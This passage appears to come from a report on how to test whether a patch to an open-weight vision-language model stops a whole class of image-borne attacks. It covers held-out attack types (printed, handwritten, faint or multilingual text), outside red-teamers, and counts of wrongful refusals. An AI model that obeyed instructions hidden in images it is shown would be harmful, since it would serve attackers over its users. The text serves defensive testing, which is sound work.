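1. Divide the class into types, such as printed text, handwriting, faint text, mixed languages and words spread across several objects. Set some whole types aside.
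2. Train the repair on the remaining types.
3. Measure the attack success rate before and after on the images used in training and on the types set aside.
4. Give the repaired weights to outside testers, with a fixed budget of time and computing power, and ask them to find new attacks of the same class.
5. Show the model harmless images, including forms and signs with instructions it should follow, and count wrongful refusals.

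If the attack success rate falls from 90% to 5% on the training images but only to 80% on the other types, the developer has fixed only the examples used in training. If it falls on both but the outside testers soon bring it back up to 70%, the class of attack still works. A low rate in all three tests, with no large rise in wrongful refusals, would be good evidence that the repair covers the class against attackers with a budget similar to the testers'.

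Setting aside whole types of attack for testing matters because a random split of prompts can make a repair look more effective than it is. Han and Takahashi kept about 40% of their prompts for testing, but took them from the same benchmarks as the prompts they used to build the patch. They acknowledge that this tests the patch on similar prompts and leaves open how it would handle a different kind of attack.

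Outside testers need the actual weights because real attackers will have them. The testers should also repeat their tests on the most popular derivatives, with and without the repair carried over from the parent model, because a repair that stops a whole class of attack images in the parent may stop only the already known ones in a fine-tuned copy.
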